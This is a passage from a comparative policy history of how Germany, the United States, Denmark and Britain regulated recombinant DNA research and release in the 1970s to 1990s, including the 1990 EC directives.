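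Nine days after the Hoechst ruling, the Bundestag held its first reading. A subcommittee heard experts in public for three days in January 1990. At the end of that month, members of the governing parties settled the final text with the federal government and the states led by the Christian Democrats. They were in a hurry partly because they expected to lose their majority in the Bundesrat after the coming election in Lower Saxony. The upheaval in East Germany drew public attention away from the bill.

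The states, led by Bavaria, secured responsibility for enforcing the law in all laboratories and plants. The health ministry had wanted a federal authority to approve the riskier experiments because it doubted that Germany had enough experts to staff several offices. Its own Federal Health Office had only five regular posts for the subject. Bavaria also insisted on ordinances that regulated every detail. One politician from the governing parties told Bandelow that the states wanted the powers but knew they had hardly any expertise, so they asked for rules strict enough to protect them in court.

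The research organisations had less success. The Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading institutes, tried and failed to return to settling such matters privately with government and industry (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, 2023).

On 29 March 1990 the Bundestag passed the bill with the votes of the governing parties. It rejected the SPD's amendments and a Green proposal to shut down all genetic engineering laboratories and plants for five years. The Bundesrat approved the law on 11 May against the votes of the SPD-led states, and it took effect six months earlier than planned.

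### What the Act required

The stated purposes of the Genetic Engineering Act were to protect people and the environment from possible dangers and to provide a legal framework for developing, using and promoting the technology. The opposition thought the second purpose weakened the first. The Act covered work in laboratories and production plants, deliberate release, and the sale of products containing engineered organisms, but not the use of genetic engineering on humans.

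The law sorted work in closed facilities into four safety levels. Level 1 was for work that posed no risk according to current science, level 2 for low risk, level 3 for moderate risk, and level 4 for high risk or good reason to suspect it. An operator's obligations depended on the level, on whether the work was commercial, and on whether the facility was new, as the table shows. Registration meant informing the authority, which then had two or three months to forbid the work.

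| Type of work | New facility and first project | Later projects |
|---|---|---|
| Research, level 1 | Registration | Written records only |
| Research, levels 2 to 4 | Permit | Registration |
| Commercial, level 1 | Permit, with a public hearing in some cases | Registration |
| Commercial, levels 2 to 4 | Permit with a public hearing | Permit |

In October 1988 Hart expected that no later statute could give the public less of a say than the emissions law did. The new Act did give the public less of a say over level 1 production, requiring a hearing only in certain cases. But it kept the public hearings at level 2 that the government's bill would have removed.

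Deliberate release always required a permit from the Federal Health Office. The applicant had to submit expert reports on the ecological and toxic effects and show that the release was unlikely to cause harm that was unacceptable in relation to its purpose. The authority could therefore permit a release that might cause some harm if the purpose was good enough.

The law gave a statutory basis to the Central Commission for Biological Safety, which had advised under the old guidelines. Ten of its 15 members had to be scientific or technical experts, and at least six of those had to work with recombinant DNA. The other five came from areas such as trade unions, industry and environmental protection. State authorities could depart from the commission's advice on facilities if they explained why in writing.

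The Act made operators liable for damage from genetic modification even if they had done nothing wrong, up to 160 million marks. The governing parties added this limit to the government's bill so that companies could get insurance, and in return extended liability to accidents caused by events outside the operator's control. A victim still had to prove that an engineered organism had caused the damage, but the law then presumed that the genetic modification was responsible. Operators at level 2 and above, and anyone releasing engineered organisms, had to arrange insurance or other cover. The Act provided no compensation for general ecological damage.

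Gill mocked the limit for implying that deputies could decide by majority vote how much a Chernobyl of genetic engineering would cost. He also thought the Act merely legalised what was happening anyway, but this understates what the permits changed. Before 1988, a company committed no offence by ignoring the guidelines, whereas the Act made deliberate violations punishable by up to five years in prison.

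### The government's answer to parliament

In December 1990 the government reported on how it was carrying out the resolution of October 1989. According to Gill, it answered many of the roughly 200 points by describing what was already going on. It did not discuss the conditions parliament had wanted to attach to research funding. Where parliament had recommended restrictions, the government either disagreed or wrote that it was still considering the matter.

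The new Act had superseded the recommendations on safety. Parliament had also asked the Central Commission for Biological Safety to tighten requirements in some areas, but the Commission rejected the request as unfounded. The government promised to act only on data protection. Hohlfeld, of the Enquete commission's secretariat, used the proverb "The jackals howl, but the caravan moves on" to sum up the Enquete commission's influence.

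The government wasn't necessarily being evasive when it described existing practice, because it may already have been doing some of what parliament wanted. If so, the resolution changed nothing on those points.

### How much the commission had to do with it

Gill accepts that the Act fulfilled the recommendation to put the safety rules into law. But he argues that citizens' groups, the Bundesrat and the courts were decisive, and that the Act only distantly resembled parliament's resolution.

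The Hoechst ruling can explain the haste of the last months but not the original decision to legislate. The cabinet decided in favour of a comprehensive statute almost a year before the ruling, and the bill was four months old when the judges stopped the plant. The ruling may still have saved the bill. Bandelow thinks it was uncertain until mid-1989 whether the parties would ever agree on a law, and he calls the ruling the most important immediate trigger.

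Gill has a better case for the Bundesrat and the citizens' groups. The emissions rule came before the cabinet's decision and gave industry a reason to want an alternative. However, companies had lived with compulsory hearings for only three months when the cabinet decided, so they were probably reacting more to what they expected from the procedure than to their experience of it.

The larger gap in Gill's explanation concerns European law. The two directives of April 1990 required member states to have binding rules by October 1991, so Germany would have needed legislation by then even if Hoechst's neighbours had never gone to court. The health ministry had used this argument in its paper well before the ruling. European law makes it very likely that some German statute would have followed within a year or two, but it doesn't account for everything in the Act, since the draft directives that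 the ministry discussed did not provide for a formal permit procedure of the German kind.

The same paper cites the Enquete commission repeatedly, but the citations alone are weak evidence that the commission influenced the law, because a ministry that wants parliament to pass a bill has every reason to quote parliament's own experts. Von Schwerin and colleagues note that the research ministry had sought a statute in 1978 and 1979, before the commission suggested one, and that the research organisations had resisted it.

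One passage in the ministry's paper is better evidence that the commission's report affected a specific choice. Officials decided against a narrow licensing law partly because they thought parliament, having received the report, would not accept it. Without the report, the government might have begun with a smaller bill, although the European plans and the first application for a release were also reasons for a broader one.

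The commission also trained three deputies who later worked on the law. Seesing and Kohn led the redrafting of the government's bill in the Bundestag. Catenhusen belonged to the opposition, but his expertise and his good relations with the governing parties gave him unusual influence in the subcommittee. Bandelow believes that the three deputies briefly knew more about the subject than the government's officials, and that Catenhusen helped to secure fairly strict requirements in some areas. Comparing the report with the Act would not reveal this kind of influence.

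Bandelow also thinks the commission made the public more alert to the risks, and that this helped Töpfer get the emissions rule through the cabinet. If he is right, the commission helped bring about one of the events that Gill credits in its place. But public concern about genetic engineering had many sources, and it is hard to say how much came from one report.

The binding safety law was therefore one of the commission's recommendations that parliament enacted for another reason. The commission probably made the law broader and better informed, but it did not determine the law's timing or form. Parliament also overruled it on the release of microorganisms, the issue on which it had asked its own members for the greatest concessions.

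## Why the United States Congress passed no genetic engineering statute

Members of Congress were drafting laws on recombinant DNA years before the Bundestag opened its inquiry. In 1977 the federal health department asked for a statute, and the chairmen of the health subcommittees in both chambers had their own bills. A newspaper reported at the time that even the drug manufacturers' association considered the department's bill basically sound. Congress passed none of them. When engineered organisms were ready to leave the laboratory in the 1980s, federal agencies regulated them under older laws on drugs, pesticides, chemicals and plant pests.

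### From a study commission to a licensing law

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, disliked how scientists had set their own rules at Asilomar. He said they were making public policy and "making it in private". Late in 1975 he and two Republican senators proposed a commission to study scientific advances, including recombinant DNA. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that the Senate passed the bill in May 1976 but it died in the House.

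The NIH issued its Guidelines the next month, and debate turned to who should have to follow them. In July 1976 Kennedy and Jacob Javits, a Republican, urged President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. Ford's administration convened a committee of federal agencies under Fredrickson, the NIH director. Its lawyers examined four existing statutes, on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of hazardous materials and communicable disease. They concluded that no existing law or combination of laws would clearly cover every use of the technique, and that opponents would probably challenge a broad reading of those laws in court. The committee therefore recommended a new statute, as Fredrickson told Congress in March 1977 in testimony printed in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977).

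Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April 1977, although he had several objections to it. Latker sent universities the text in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. The bill would have allowed people to produce or possess recombinant DNA only in licensed facilities, as part of registered projects, and in line with federal standards, which would initially have been the NIH Guidelines. It would also have let inspectors enter laboratories and take samples, and barred employers from dismissing staff for helping to enforce the law.

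Kennedy soon rewrote the bill so that a new federal commission would license laboratories. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, reported that six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology. That majority fitted Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar, since he thought the public had a right to help make decisions about the research. The commission could have revoked licences and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill.

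In June 1977 Paul Rogers of Florida introduced the main House bill, which left regulation with the health secretary. It also covered trade secrets, which Latker had found the administration's bill did not address. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977) treated a research hypothesis or experimental design as confidential, and an official who deliberately leaked one could have gone to prison for a year. The secretary could still have released such information to protect health or the environment.

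Spivak and colleagues count 14 distinct bills between the publication of the Guidelines and the end of 1978, all introduced by Democrats. Some proposed only another study commission, while others proposed licences and penalties, with fines from $1,000 to $50,000. Fredrickson counts 12 bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, but Naumann's *Federal Regulation of Recombinant DNA Technology* (1986) gives 16 bills and 26 hearings for 1977 alone. The totals probably differ because members reintroduced some bills with small changes.

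### Why the bills stalled

One common explanation is that scientists lobbied against the bills. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties, and Fredrickson recalls that this began to overcome their indifference. In June, 137 participants at a molecular biology conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. One senior biologist said the bill smacked of Lysenkoism, the Soviet campaign that had subordinated genetics to politics. Fredrickson writes that legislators steadily lost enthusiasm after these appeals.

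But scientists and universities also lobbied in favour of legislation. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, told a House subcommittee in March 1977 that enforceable rules were urgently needed for work without federal money (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Harvard drafted a bill itself. Chira, in *Playing to Win*, reported in March 1978 that the university had hired a lobbyist and joined with others in a group called "Friends of DNA". A congressional aide called the bill then before the House "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Lobbying can therefore explain why Kennedy's version ran into trouble, but not why Congress failed to pass a version that universities liked.

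Naumann attributes Congress's failure to pass a statute to new evidence that most experiments were safe, and to the NIH's plans to relax the Guidelines. In April 1977 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, one of the scientists who had first called for caution, sent the NIH a long letter arguing for looser rules. A workshop in June reviewed what biologists knew about the bacteria they were using. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were advancing just as several of those who had raised the alarm were becoming less worried.

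The evidence did not persuade everyone. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the NIH had no programme for measuring the danger. One experiment meant to help measure it put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. A neighbour sued to stop it, and a court did not refuse his request until March 1978. The House commerce committee approved a bill that same month, so the previous year's reassuring evidence had evidently not ended the effort to legislate. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technique's medical promise may also have reduced demand for a law. Their example, human insulin from bacteria, dates from September 1978, when the bills were already in trouble.

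The dispute over local rules fits the timing better. Maryland and New York had passed their own laws on the research, and several cities had issued rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted experiments for seven months while it decided what to do. Harvard researchers resented the delay, especially when a group in California made a discovery the Harvard researchers thought they could have pursued. Universities wanted a federal standard that would override stricter local ones. A geneticist at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) warned Kennedy that without such a standard the debate would start again in every locality. Environmental groups wanted communities to be able to set stricter rules than the federal government, and Kennedy agreed.

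Members of the House were divided too. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* describes how the commerce committee approved a bill that left states and towns almost no room to set their own standards. Two weeks later another House panel approved a text that allowed state regulation where it was "necessary". Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that Senate aides did not expect the Senate to pass any bill without some form of federal override. Kennedy opposed an override, and there were rumours that he might withdraw his bill.

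Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the House legislation, thought the members were fighting over very little. He wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody had proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. The bills differed in how officials would administer the Guidelines, and members had proposed so many amendments on procedure that progress stopped. He also blamed scientists who misunderstood administrative law. Zimmerman was trying to win support for a compromise and had reason to play down the differences, but the bills support his claim about the standards.

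His compromise was a two-year law that would have applied the Guidelines' containment rules to everyone, with inspections, court orders and a fine of $5,000, while a commission studied the longer-term uses of genetic engineering. A town could have kept a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Fredrickson called this the most promising solution so far. The clause on local rules caused the most trouble, as Zimmerman had expected.

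The existing Guidelines also made it easier for Congress to give up on a statute, because laboratories would still have rules. The drug manufacturers' association had adopted the Guidelines as its standard. Stanford University's licenses for the patented Cohen-Boyer method of gene splicing required companies to state that they intended to follow the containment rules. By May 1978 even Kennedy was looking for a way to do without a statute. He and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to consider imposing the Guidelines under the law on communicable disease. Califano's lawyers thought this might exceed his powers. When the NIH issued its relaxed Guidelines that December, Califano instead asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers over companies.

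The opposition of 1977 and the new evidence probably removed the pressure for a strict law, and the dispute over local rules then blocked a mild one. Congress could leave that dispute unresolved because the Guidelines were already in place. Zimmerman's bill might not have changed much even if Congress had passed it in 1978, because it would have expired by about 1980, before the first serious dispute over releasing an engineered organism.

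### Congress looks at deliberate release

Naumann found no bills and no hearings on recombinant DNA regulation in the Congress of 1981 and 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical subjects for members of both parties, did the main congressional work on genetic engineering in those years. Thirty representatives had asked for an assessment of recombinant DNA in 1976. The office published a much broader report in 1981, covering microbes in the drug, chemical and food industries as well as plant and animal breeding. The report set out options on the risks of genetic engineering, the patenting of living organisms and the public's part in decisions. Because a list of options can be consistent with almost anything Congress later does, including taking no action, the report's influence is harder to trace than that of the German commission.

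By 1983 companies and universities were preparing field trials. McChesney and Adler asked in *Biotechnology Released From the Lab* (1983) whether existing statutes or a comprehensive law on genetic engineering would protect the environment better. That June two House subcommittees held a joint hearing, *Environmental implications of genetic engineering* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1983). One was the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight, chaired by Al Gore of Tennessee. His staff followed with a 160-page report, *The environmental implications of genetic engineering* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984).

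The White House published its first proposal for a Coordinated Framework at the end of 1984, ten months after the staff report. The hearing and report may have hastened the proposal, but the dates alone do not prove it. Between the report and the proposal, a federal judge stopped the country's best-known field trial, which gave the administration another strong reason to settle which agencies had authority.

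### The ice-minus bacteria in court

Some common bacteria make frost damage worse because ice crystals form around them. Plants without these bacteria can survive temperatures several degrees lower. Steven Lindow and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the genes responsible and produced "ice-minus" bacteria. They planned to spray these on potato plants in a small, isolated field in northern California.

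The researchers had already released similar bacteria that they had made using mutation-causing chemicals. That test needed no NIH review because it did not involve recombinant DNA. The newer bacteria did need approval, even though the researchers knew exactly which genes they had changed and the bacteria could not spontaneously revert to their original form. The NIH rules were process-based, meaning that they applied according to the technique used, so the better-understood organism received more scrutiny.

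The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee supported the experiment in October 1982, but the NIH withheld approval because of questions about the environment and the need for six test sites. The researchers reduced the plan to one site, and the NIH approved it in June 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, then sued.

The Foundation relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1969 law requiring federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. The NIH had prepared a full environmental statement for its original Guidelines, which prohibited deliberate release. It later changed the rule to allow releases but did not prepare a new statement. The Foundation also complained that the advisory committee included no ecologist, botanist, plant pathologist or population geneticist. The NIH added an ecologist, Frances Sharples, in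 March 1984, while the case was pending.

In May 1984 Judge John Sirica stopped the Berkeley field trial and barred the NIH from approving similar ones until it had assessed deliberate release as a whole. The NIH objected that it had received only three proposals, which were too different to allow any general conclusion. It also argued that the order would prevent the experiments that could reveal the risks. In February 1985 an appeals court lifted the general ban but kept the halt on the Berkeley trial. The judges had found only "scattered, conclusory statements" that the trial would have no environmental impact.

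Sirica's order did not cover commercial proposals, and two weeks later the advisory committee approved a nearly identical trial by a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences. Associations representing universities told the appeals court that university research would be harmed if the same restrictions did not apply to industry. The bills of 1977 would have closed this gap between publicly and privately funded work, although in this case it was the publicly funded researchers who had to wait.

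The American ruling put much less pressure on lawmakers than the Hoechst ruling later did in Germany, where only parliament could remove the obstacle. The American courts found that the NIH had neglected its duties under an existing statute, which the agency could correct by itself. It did so with a 60-page assessment of the bacteria's likely effects on crops, insects, animals and the local climate, and then approved the experiment again.

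### How the Coordinated Framework divided the work

In 1986, the White House published the final Coordinated Framework, which set out how the EPA, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture would regulate biotechnology under existing statutes. It aimed at product-based regulation, in which a product's properties or use trigger the rules, regardless of how it was made. The FDA had already said in its part of the 1984 proposal that using biotechnology did not in itself require a different administrative procedure. The table shows the main powers that Naumann describes.

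| Engineered product | Agency | Existing law | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, including many forms of gene therapy | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Approval before sale |
| Microbe used as a pesticide | EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | Notice before a small field test, and in some cases a permit |
| Most other commercial microbes | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | Notice 90 days before manufacture |
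| Organism that may harm plants | Department of Agriculture | Federal Plant Pest Act | Permission to import it or move it between states |

The agencies reviewed the ice-minus bacteria under this system while still building it. The NIH Guidelines covered the university's laboratory work. For the field trial, the bacteria counted as a pesticide because they were meant to replace the harmful natural ones. The administration removed the NIH advisory committee's authority over such trials, and the EPA took over.

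Anyone planning even a small outdoor test of an engineered pesticide had to notify the EPA, which had 90 days to review the possible effects. If the EPA saw a significant hazard, it could require an experimental use permit. Reviewers wanted to know what the product contained, whether it was toxic to people and what it might do to other species. The chemical company Monsanto submitted 800 pages of data for one microbe. Companies also had to register a pesticide before selling it.

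Advanced Genetic Sciences received the first permit for an engineered microbial pesticide in 1985. The EPA suspended it in March 1986 over false data and began to investigate the company's testing. In May the agency gave the University of California a permit for the potato trial. Both groups sprayed their bacteria outdoors in April 1987, more than four years after the Berkeley proposal first came before the NIH committee.

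The EPA would have needed a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, if the Berkeley group had designed a microbe to break down oil. The act covers chemical substances, which it defines as "any organic or inorganic substance of a particular molecular identity". The EPA interpreted this to include DNA and whole engineered organisms. In 1977 the government's lawyers had advised against relying on the act, but they were looking for a law that would cover all research, while the EPA now needed one mainly for commercial products.

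### Whether existing law was enough

The best argument for using existing law was that agencies could start at once, with staff who already knew the products. This worked well for drugs. The FDA could judge insulin made by bacteria as it judged other drugs, and approved it in 1982. In Germany, Hoechst was still fighting for permission to run its insulin plant in 1989. In a case about generic drugs, the Supreme Court confirmed that a new version of an approved drug could need its own approval. Naumann concluded that this would apply to versions made with recombinant DNA.

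Scientific advice later supported the product-based approach too. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that organisms made with recombinant DNA posed no unique risks. According to the National Academies, it recommended assessing an organism's traits, its intended use and its ability to survive and spread in a particular environment. This advice weakened the argument for a separate genetic engineering statute, but it came a year after the Framework, so it cannot explain why the government chose existing law.

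Naumann wanted Congress to pass a statute anyway. She doubted that the agencies had the expertise claimed for them, because they knew their own fields but had little experience with recombinant DNA. An EPA official told her that if there were few studies of an engineered pesticide, reviewers might have only data on similar conventional substances. The FDA's powers depended on interstate commerce, so they might not cover a doctor who made and used a gene therapy within one state. The Department of Agriculture also had a conflict of interest, because it was regulating engineered organisms while spending $28.5 million on biotechnology grants and putting a human growth hormone gene into farm animals.

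She worried most about disagreements between agencies. Both the NIH and the FDA claimed authority over gene therapy, for example, and a senior FDA official publicly complained that the NIH's working groups had too many members who were not scientists. In November 1985 the White House created the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, where the regulatory and research agencies could discuss such disagreements, but it could not overrule any of them. Gore, by then a senator, objected that it had "no authority" to settle disputes or set common policies. His former subcommittee returned to the subject in *Issues in the federal regulation of biotechnology* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1986), a report on regulation from research to release.

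One proposal would have created a review board within the health department, with power over all the agencies. Critics thought the board would favour the NIH, which belonged to the same department, and would delay every application with a second review. Naumann suggested an independent commission that would step in only when an agency or applicant appealed, and could write rules where no agency had any. This would have avoided most of the delay, but it needed an act of Congress, and the existing agencies had little reason to support a body that could overrule them.

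She was right about the coordinating committee. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that the EPA announced it would attend no more meetings until the committee was reformed. She was wrong in her broader prediction that rapid progress in the field would soon overwhelm the regulatory system. The three agencies continued to divide the work for decades, and Congress never replaced that arrangement with a single genetic engineering law.

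The agencies' reliance on older laws has still left their rules open to legal challenge, as the lawyers feared in 1977. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the Department of Agriculture's 2020 regulations on engineered plants, and the department went back to its earlier rules. The National Academies found in 2026 that responsibility for biotechnology was still spread across agencies and policies with different triggers for regulation, which caused gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies.

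Their main concern was synthetic cells, which researchers build to imitate some or all of the functions of living ones. Many fall between a chemical mixture and an organism. Some come under chemical safety rules because the usual biosafety rules do not cover them, even though regulators may know little about how long they would persist in the environment or how they would interact with living things. In the 1980s the EPA had to treat a living bacterium as a chemical to regulate it. Synthetic cells raise a similar problem, because regulators must again fit something new into one of two older categories.

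A statute from the 1970s might not have handled this better. Zimmerman's bill would have written the 1976 definition of recombinant DNA into law, partly to stop states from regulating whatever the definition left out. In 2013 the NIH was able to broaden its Guidelines to include synthetic DNA without asking Congress, but a statute with a fixed definition would have needed an amendment. Naumann's commission would have better addressed the weaknesses that did appear, since it could have settled disputes between agencies and made rules for products that no existing law covered.

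## Denmark, Britain and the European directives of 1990

In June 1986, the same month the White House published the final Coordinated Framework, the Danish parliament took the opposite approach and passed a law specifically on genetic engineering. The Environment and Gene Technology Act prohibited the release of engineered organisms except in special cases. Britain legislated in 1990, in one part of a much larger environmental law. That year the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, also adopted two directives, which member states must implement through their own laws. One required Denmark to give up its ban.

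### Danish officials draft three laws

From 1976, Danish researchers voluntarily registered their gene-splicing experiments with a committee set up by the state research councils. In 1977 the committee asked for another body to take over the task, and in 1982 it called its own legal basis doubtful because it could do almost nothing to anyone who ignored it. In October 1983 the interior minister appointed a new committee to design a public system for supervising both research and industry, and to draft any legislation the system needed.

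A judge chaired the new committee. Most of the other members were civil servants from the ministries that might have to run the system, and none was a member of parliament. The minister told the members to leave ethics aside because a separate committee was dealing with it. The ethics committee's report, *The Price of Progress*, appeared in October 1984 and also covered artificial fertilisation and prenatal diagnosis.

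The officials on the interior ministry's gene-splicing committee met 21 times and finished in May 1985. Their report, *Genteknologi og sikkerhed* (Indenrigsministeriets gensplejsningsudvalg, 1985), found that existing law could deal with worker safety and infectious diseases, but not with the environment or farming. The majority thought gene splicing much less dangerous than people had assumed in the 1970s. They still wanted new laws, mainly because almost all the reassuring experience came from research. Industrial use might carry more serious risks, and companies had less of a tradition of reporting voluntarily. The majority also expected a law to help the technology by showing that society accepted it.

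The committee produced three bills: one on research for the interior ministry, one on production and products for the environment ministry, and one on farming for the agriculture ministry. The majority preferred a single law for all production, but gave way because the environment and agriculture ministries each insisted on their own. Shortly before the committee finished its work, three groups of members announced that they would dissent. The industry ministry's representative found the system too complicated for companies facing foreign competition, and the labour ministry's representative saw no need for such an extensive law on research. The chairman of the registration committee, which had once asked the government to look into legislation, now opposed it altogether.

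The public had little part in this work. The committee considered circulating discussion papers but dropped the idea for lack of time, and wrote that the debate after publication would therefore matter a great deal.

### Parliament sets a deadline

Two Danish drug companies, Novo and Nordisk Gentofte, made the question urgent. They wanted to manufacture with engineered organisms, and since no law dealt with this, they applied for permits under the rules for heavily polluting industry. In a debate in the Danish parliament on 4 February 1986, Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party pointed out that the companies would have broken no law if they had simply started (Folketinget, 1986). He had also asked the environment minister, Christian Christensen, whether anyone in Denmark had permission for a field trial like the American one with ice-minus bacteria, and was shocked to learn that no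 law prevented people from releasing engineered organisms on private land. Even the voluntary register was breaking down. Nordisk Gentofte had stopped reporting its experiments because its competitor Novo sat on the registration committee.

Rahbæk Møller said that the officials' report consisted mainly of a quarrel between ministries, which parliament now had to settle. On behalf of seven parties, he proposed a motion ordering Christensen to introduce a bill by 2 April. The motion also barred the authorities from approving new applications for industrial use until a new law was in place, or until 1 June at the latest. This halt did not cover the two applications that had prompted the debate, because they had already been submitted. Parliament adopted the motion by a very large majority.

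Christensen and the agriculture minister each had a bill ready for the first reading on 8 April. According to Folketinget (1986), Ove Jensen of the right-wing Progress Party complained that companies would have to apply in two or three places. Anne Grete Holmsgård of the Left Socialists objected that the environment ministry had only about half a dozen specialists and had conceded, in the notes to its own bill, that science could not yet predict what would happen to an organism after its release. She concluded that the minister should not have the power to permit releases.

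Christensen replied that wide powers were necessary in a field where nobody could foresee every problem. The Act passed on 4 June with the support of almost every party, and took effect little more than two months after he introduced the bill. In *Redegørelse af 14/1 87 om loven om miljø og genteknologi*, his report to parliament on the law's first year and a half, Christensen (1988) wrote that industry had accepted the Act's basic principles beforehand.

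### The ban and its exception

The Act seems to have been stricter than the bill about releasing genetically engineered organisms. In April, Christensen and his supporters had described release as one of several activities that would need approval. A speaker in Folketinget later summarised the Act's main rule as a ban, even for trials, with the minister able to make an exception only where the effects on nature, the environment and health were well understood and acceptable. The officials' committee had also proposed approvals, so the ban, the best-known feature of the Danish law, did not come from the inquiry. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, attributes this "virtual ban" to the heated public debate of the mid-1980s.

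The environmental group NOAH welcomed the law but told The Scientist that its effectiveness remained to be seen (*Danes Ban Genetic Release*). A law could not create public trust by itself, and parliament paid for an information campaign that ran from 1987 to 1990. In 1987 the new Danish Board of Technology also held its first consensus conference, where a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Most of Denmark's organised public consultation thus came after the Act.

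The exception had its first full test in 1989. A Danish sugar company wanted to plant two engineered sugar beets on a small plot on the island of Lolland, one that tolerated the weedkiller Roundup and one that resisted a viral disease. The environment minister recommended approval and put the case to parliament. In the debate of 24 May (Folketinget, 1989), the Social Democrats said they were worried that farmers would go on relying on weedkillers if breeders adapted crops to them, not that the beets would spread. They also found it odd to give final permission before the company had finished the required tests. The Conservatives argued that a refusal would only move the trial to another country, where Denmark would have no say over its safety. In another debate two weeks earlier (Folketinget, 1989), Knud Lind of the Progress Party had similarly complained that Danish companies could already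 hold such trials just across the border.

Christensen had promised parliament a report before the first release. Reporting to parliament became a regular practice, although the Act did not require it. Pagh (2006), in *GMO regulation in Denmark*, writes that in every case since 1986 the authorities had informed parliament's environment committee of the draft decision before making it final. By 2003 the authorities had decided 40 applications for trials.

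It is less clear whether the law helped industry, as the officials had predicted. *Biotechnology regulation*, a study of the Danish debates, found that the rules generally reduced uncertainty for companies and promoted their development. Christensen, however, reported in January 1988 that opponents had appealed against all three production permits issued so far, for insulin, growth hormone and an enzyme. Under the new Act, a company could not normally use its permit until the appeal was over. He thought this might hold back useful development without any matching benefit to the environment. The two findings are compatible, since a company may prefer slow rules to no rules, especially when its neighbours are suspicious.

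### Britain moves from the laboratory to the field

Unlike the NIH Guidelines, British rules soon bound privately funded laboratories too. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to advise laboratories on individual experiments. It included scientists, trade unionists who spoke for laboratory staff, and people appointed to represent the public. In 1978, regulations obliged every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before starting such experiments. Britain could do this quickly because it already had a general law on safety at work, under which the regulations were made. The Danish officials named Britain among the countries whose rules they had found useful to study.

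The group also changed how laboratories assessed risk. Under a scheme devised by the biologist Sydney Brenner, researchers estimated how likely an escaped organism was to reach vulnerable tissue in a person, how likely the foreign gene was to be active there, and how much damage its product could do. They combined the three estimates to choose a level of containment. Whether the group reviewed an experiment still depended on the technique used, but the precautions depended on what the organism could plausibly do.

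In 1984 a committee under the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, replaced the group. The committee soon had to consider field trials and wrote guidelines for them. But its powers came from a law meant to protect people from hazards at work, and the main concern about field trials was harm to wildlife and crops.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent experts that advised the government, examined this problem in its report of July 1989. Like the ecologists who advised the German commission, it drew on experience with foreign species. Most have done little damage, but a few have become serious pests, and nobody can recall them. The Royal Commission wanted legal control over releases, with experts examining each proposal, rather than a general ban.

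The government introduced the Environmental Protection Bill five months later, and it became law in November 1990. The table compares the report's main recommendations with Part VI of the Act, which deals with genetically modified organisms.

| Royal Commission, 1989 | Environmental Protection Act 1990, Part VI |
|---|---|
| Nobody should release an engineered organism without a licence | Section 111 requires the environment secretary's consent in cases that regulations specify |
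| Experts should examine proposed releases | Section 124 requires the secretary to appoint an advisory committee |
| Those who release organisms should have a duty of care towards the environment | Section 109 requires them to keep informed of the risks, use the best available techniques that do not cost too much, and refrain if a risk of damage remains |
| The public should be able to see what is being released | Section 122 creates a public register, and section 123 allows some information to stay off it |

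The match is close, but European law could again explain it. The European Commission, which drafts Community legislation, had published its proposals in July 1988, a year before the Royal Commission reported. Britain would therefore have needed a licensing system anyway. The public register is better evidence of the report's influence, because the release directive did not require one. The expert committee is weaker evidence, since Britain had used such committees from the start.

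The licensing system became fully operational only in February 1993, when detailed regulations took effect, more than a year after the Community's deadline.

### The two directives

The Community adopted both directives on 23 April 1990. Directive 90/219 covers the "contained use" of engineered microorganisms, meaning their use in closed facilities. Directive 90/220 covers the deliberate release of engineered organisms, including plants and animals, and the sale of products that contain them.

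The directives rested on different articles of the Community treaty, which mattered a great deal to Denmark. The contained-use directive was an environmental measure, so member states could set stricter rules than it required. The release directive was a common-market measure, which needed only a qualified majority of governments and left countries little room to keep stricter rules.

The German text collected by Deml, Schiemann and Landsmann (1997), in *Europäische und nationale Regelungen für gentechnisch veränderte Organismen (GVO)*, shows how the contained-use directive worked. Group I consisted of microorganisms that met a list of safety criteria, and Group II of all others. Small-scale work meant teaching, research or other non-commercial work, in cultures of, for example, up to ten litres, the same limit as at Asilomar. The user's duties depended on both distinctions:

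| Type of work | First use of a facility | Later projects |
|---|---|---|
| Group I, small-scale | Notify, and start after 90 days unless the authority objects | Keep records |
| Group I, other | Notify, and start after 90 days unless the authority objects | Notify, and start after 60 days unless the authority objects |
| Group II, small-scale | Wait for consent | Notify, and start after 60 days unless the authority objects |
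| Group II, other | Wait for consent | Wait for consent |

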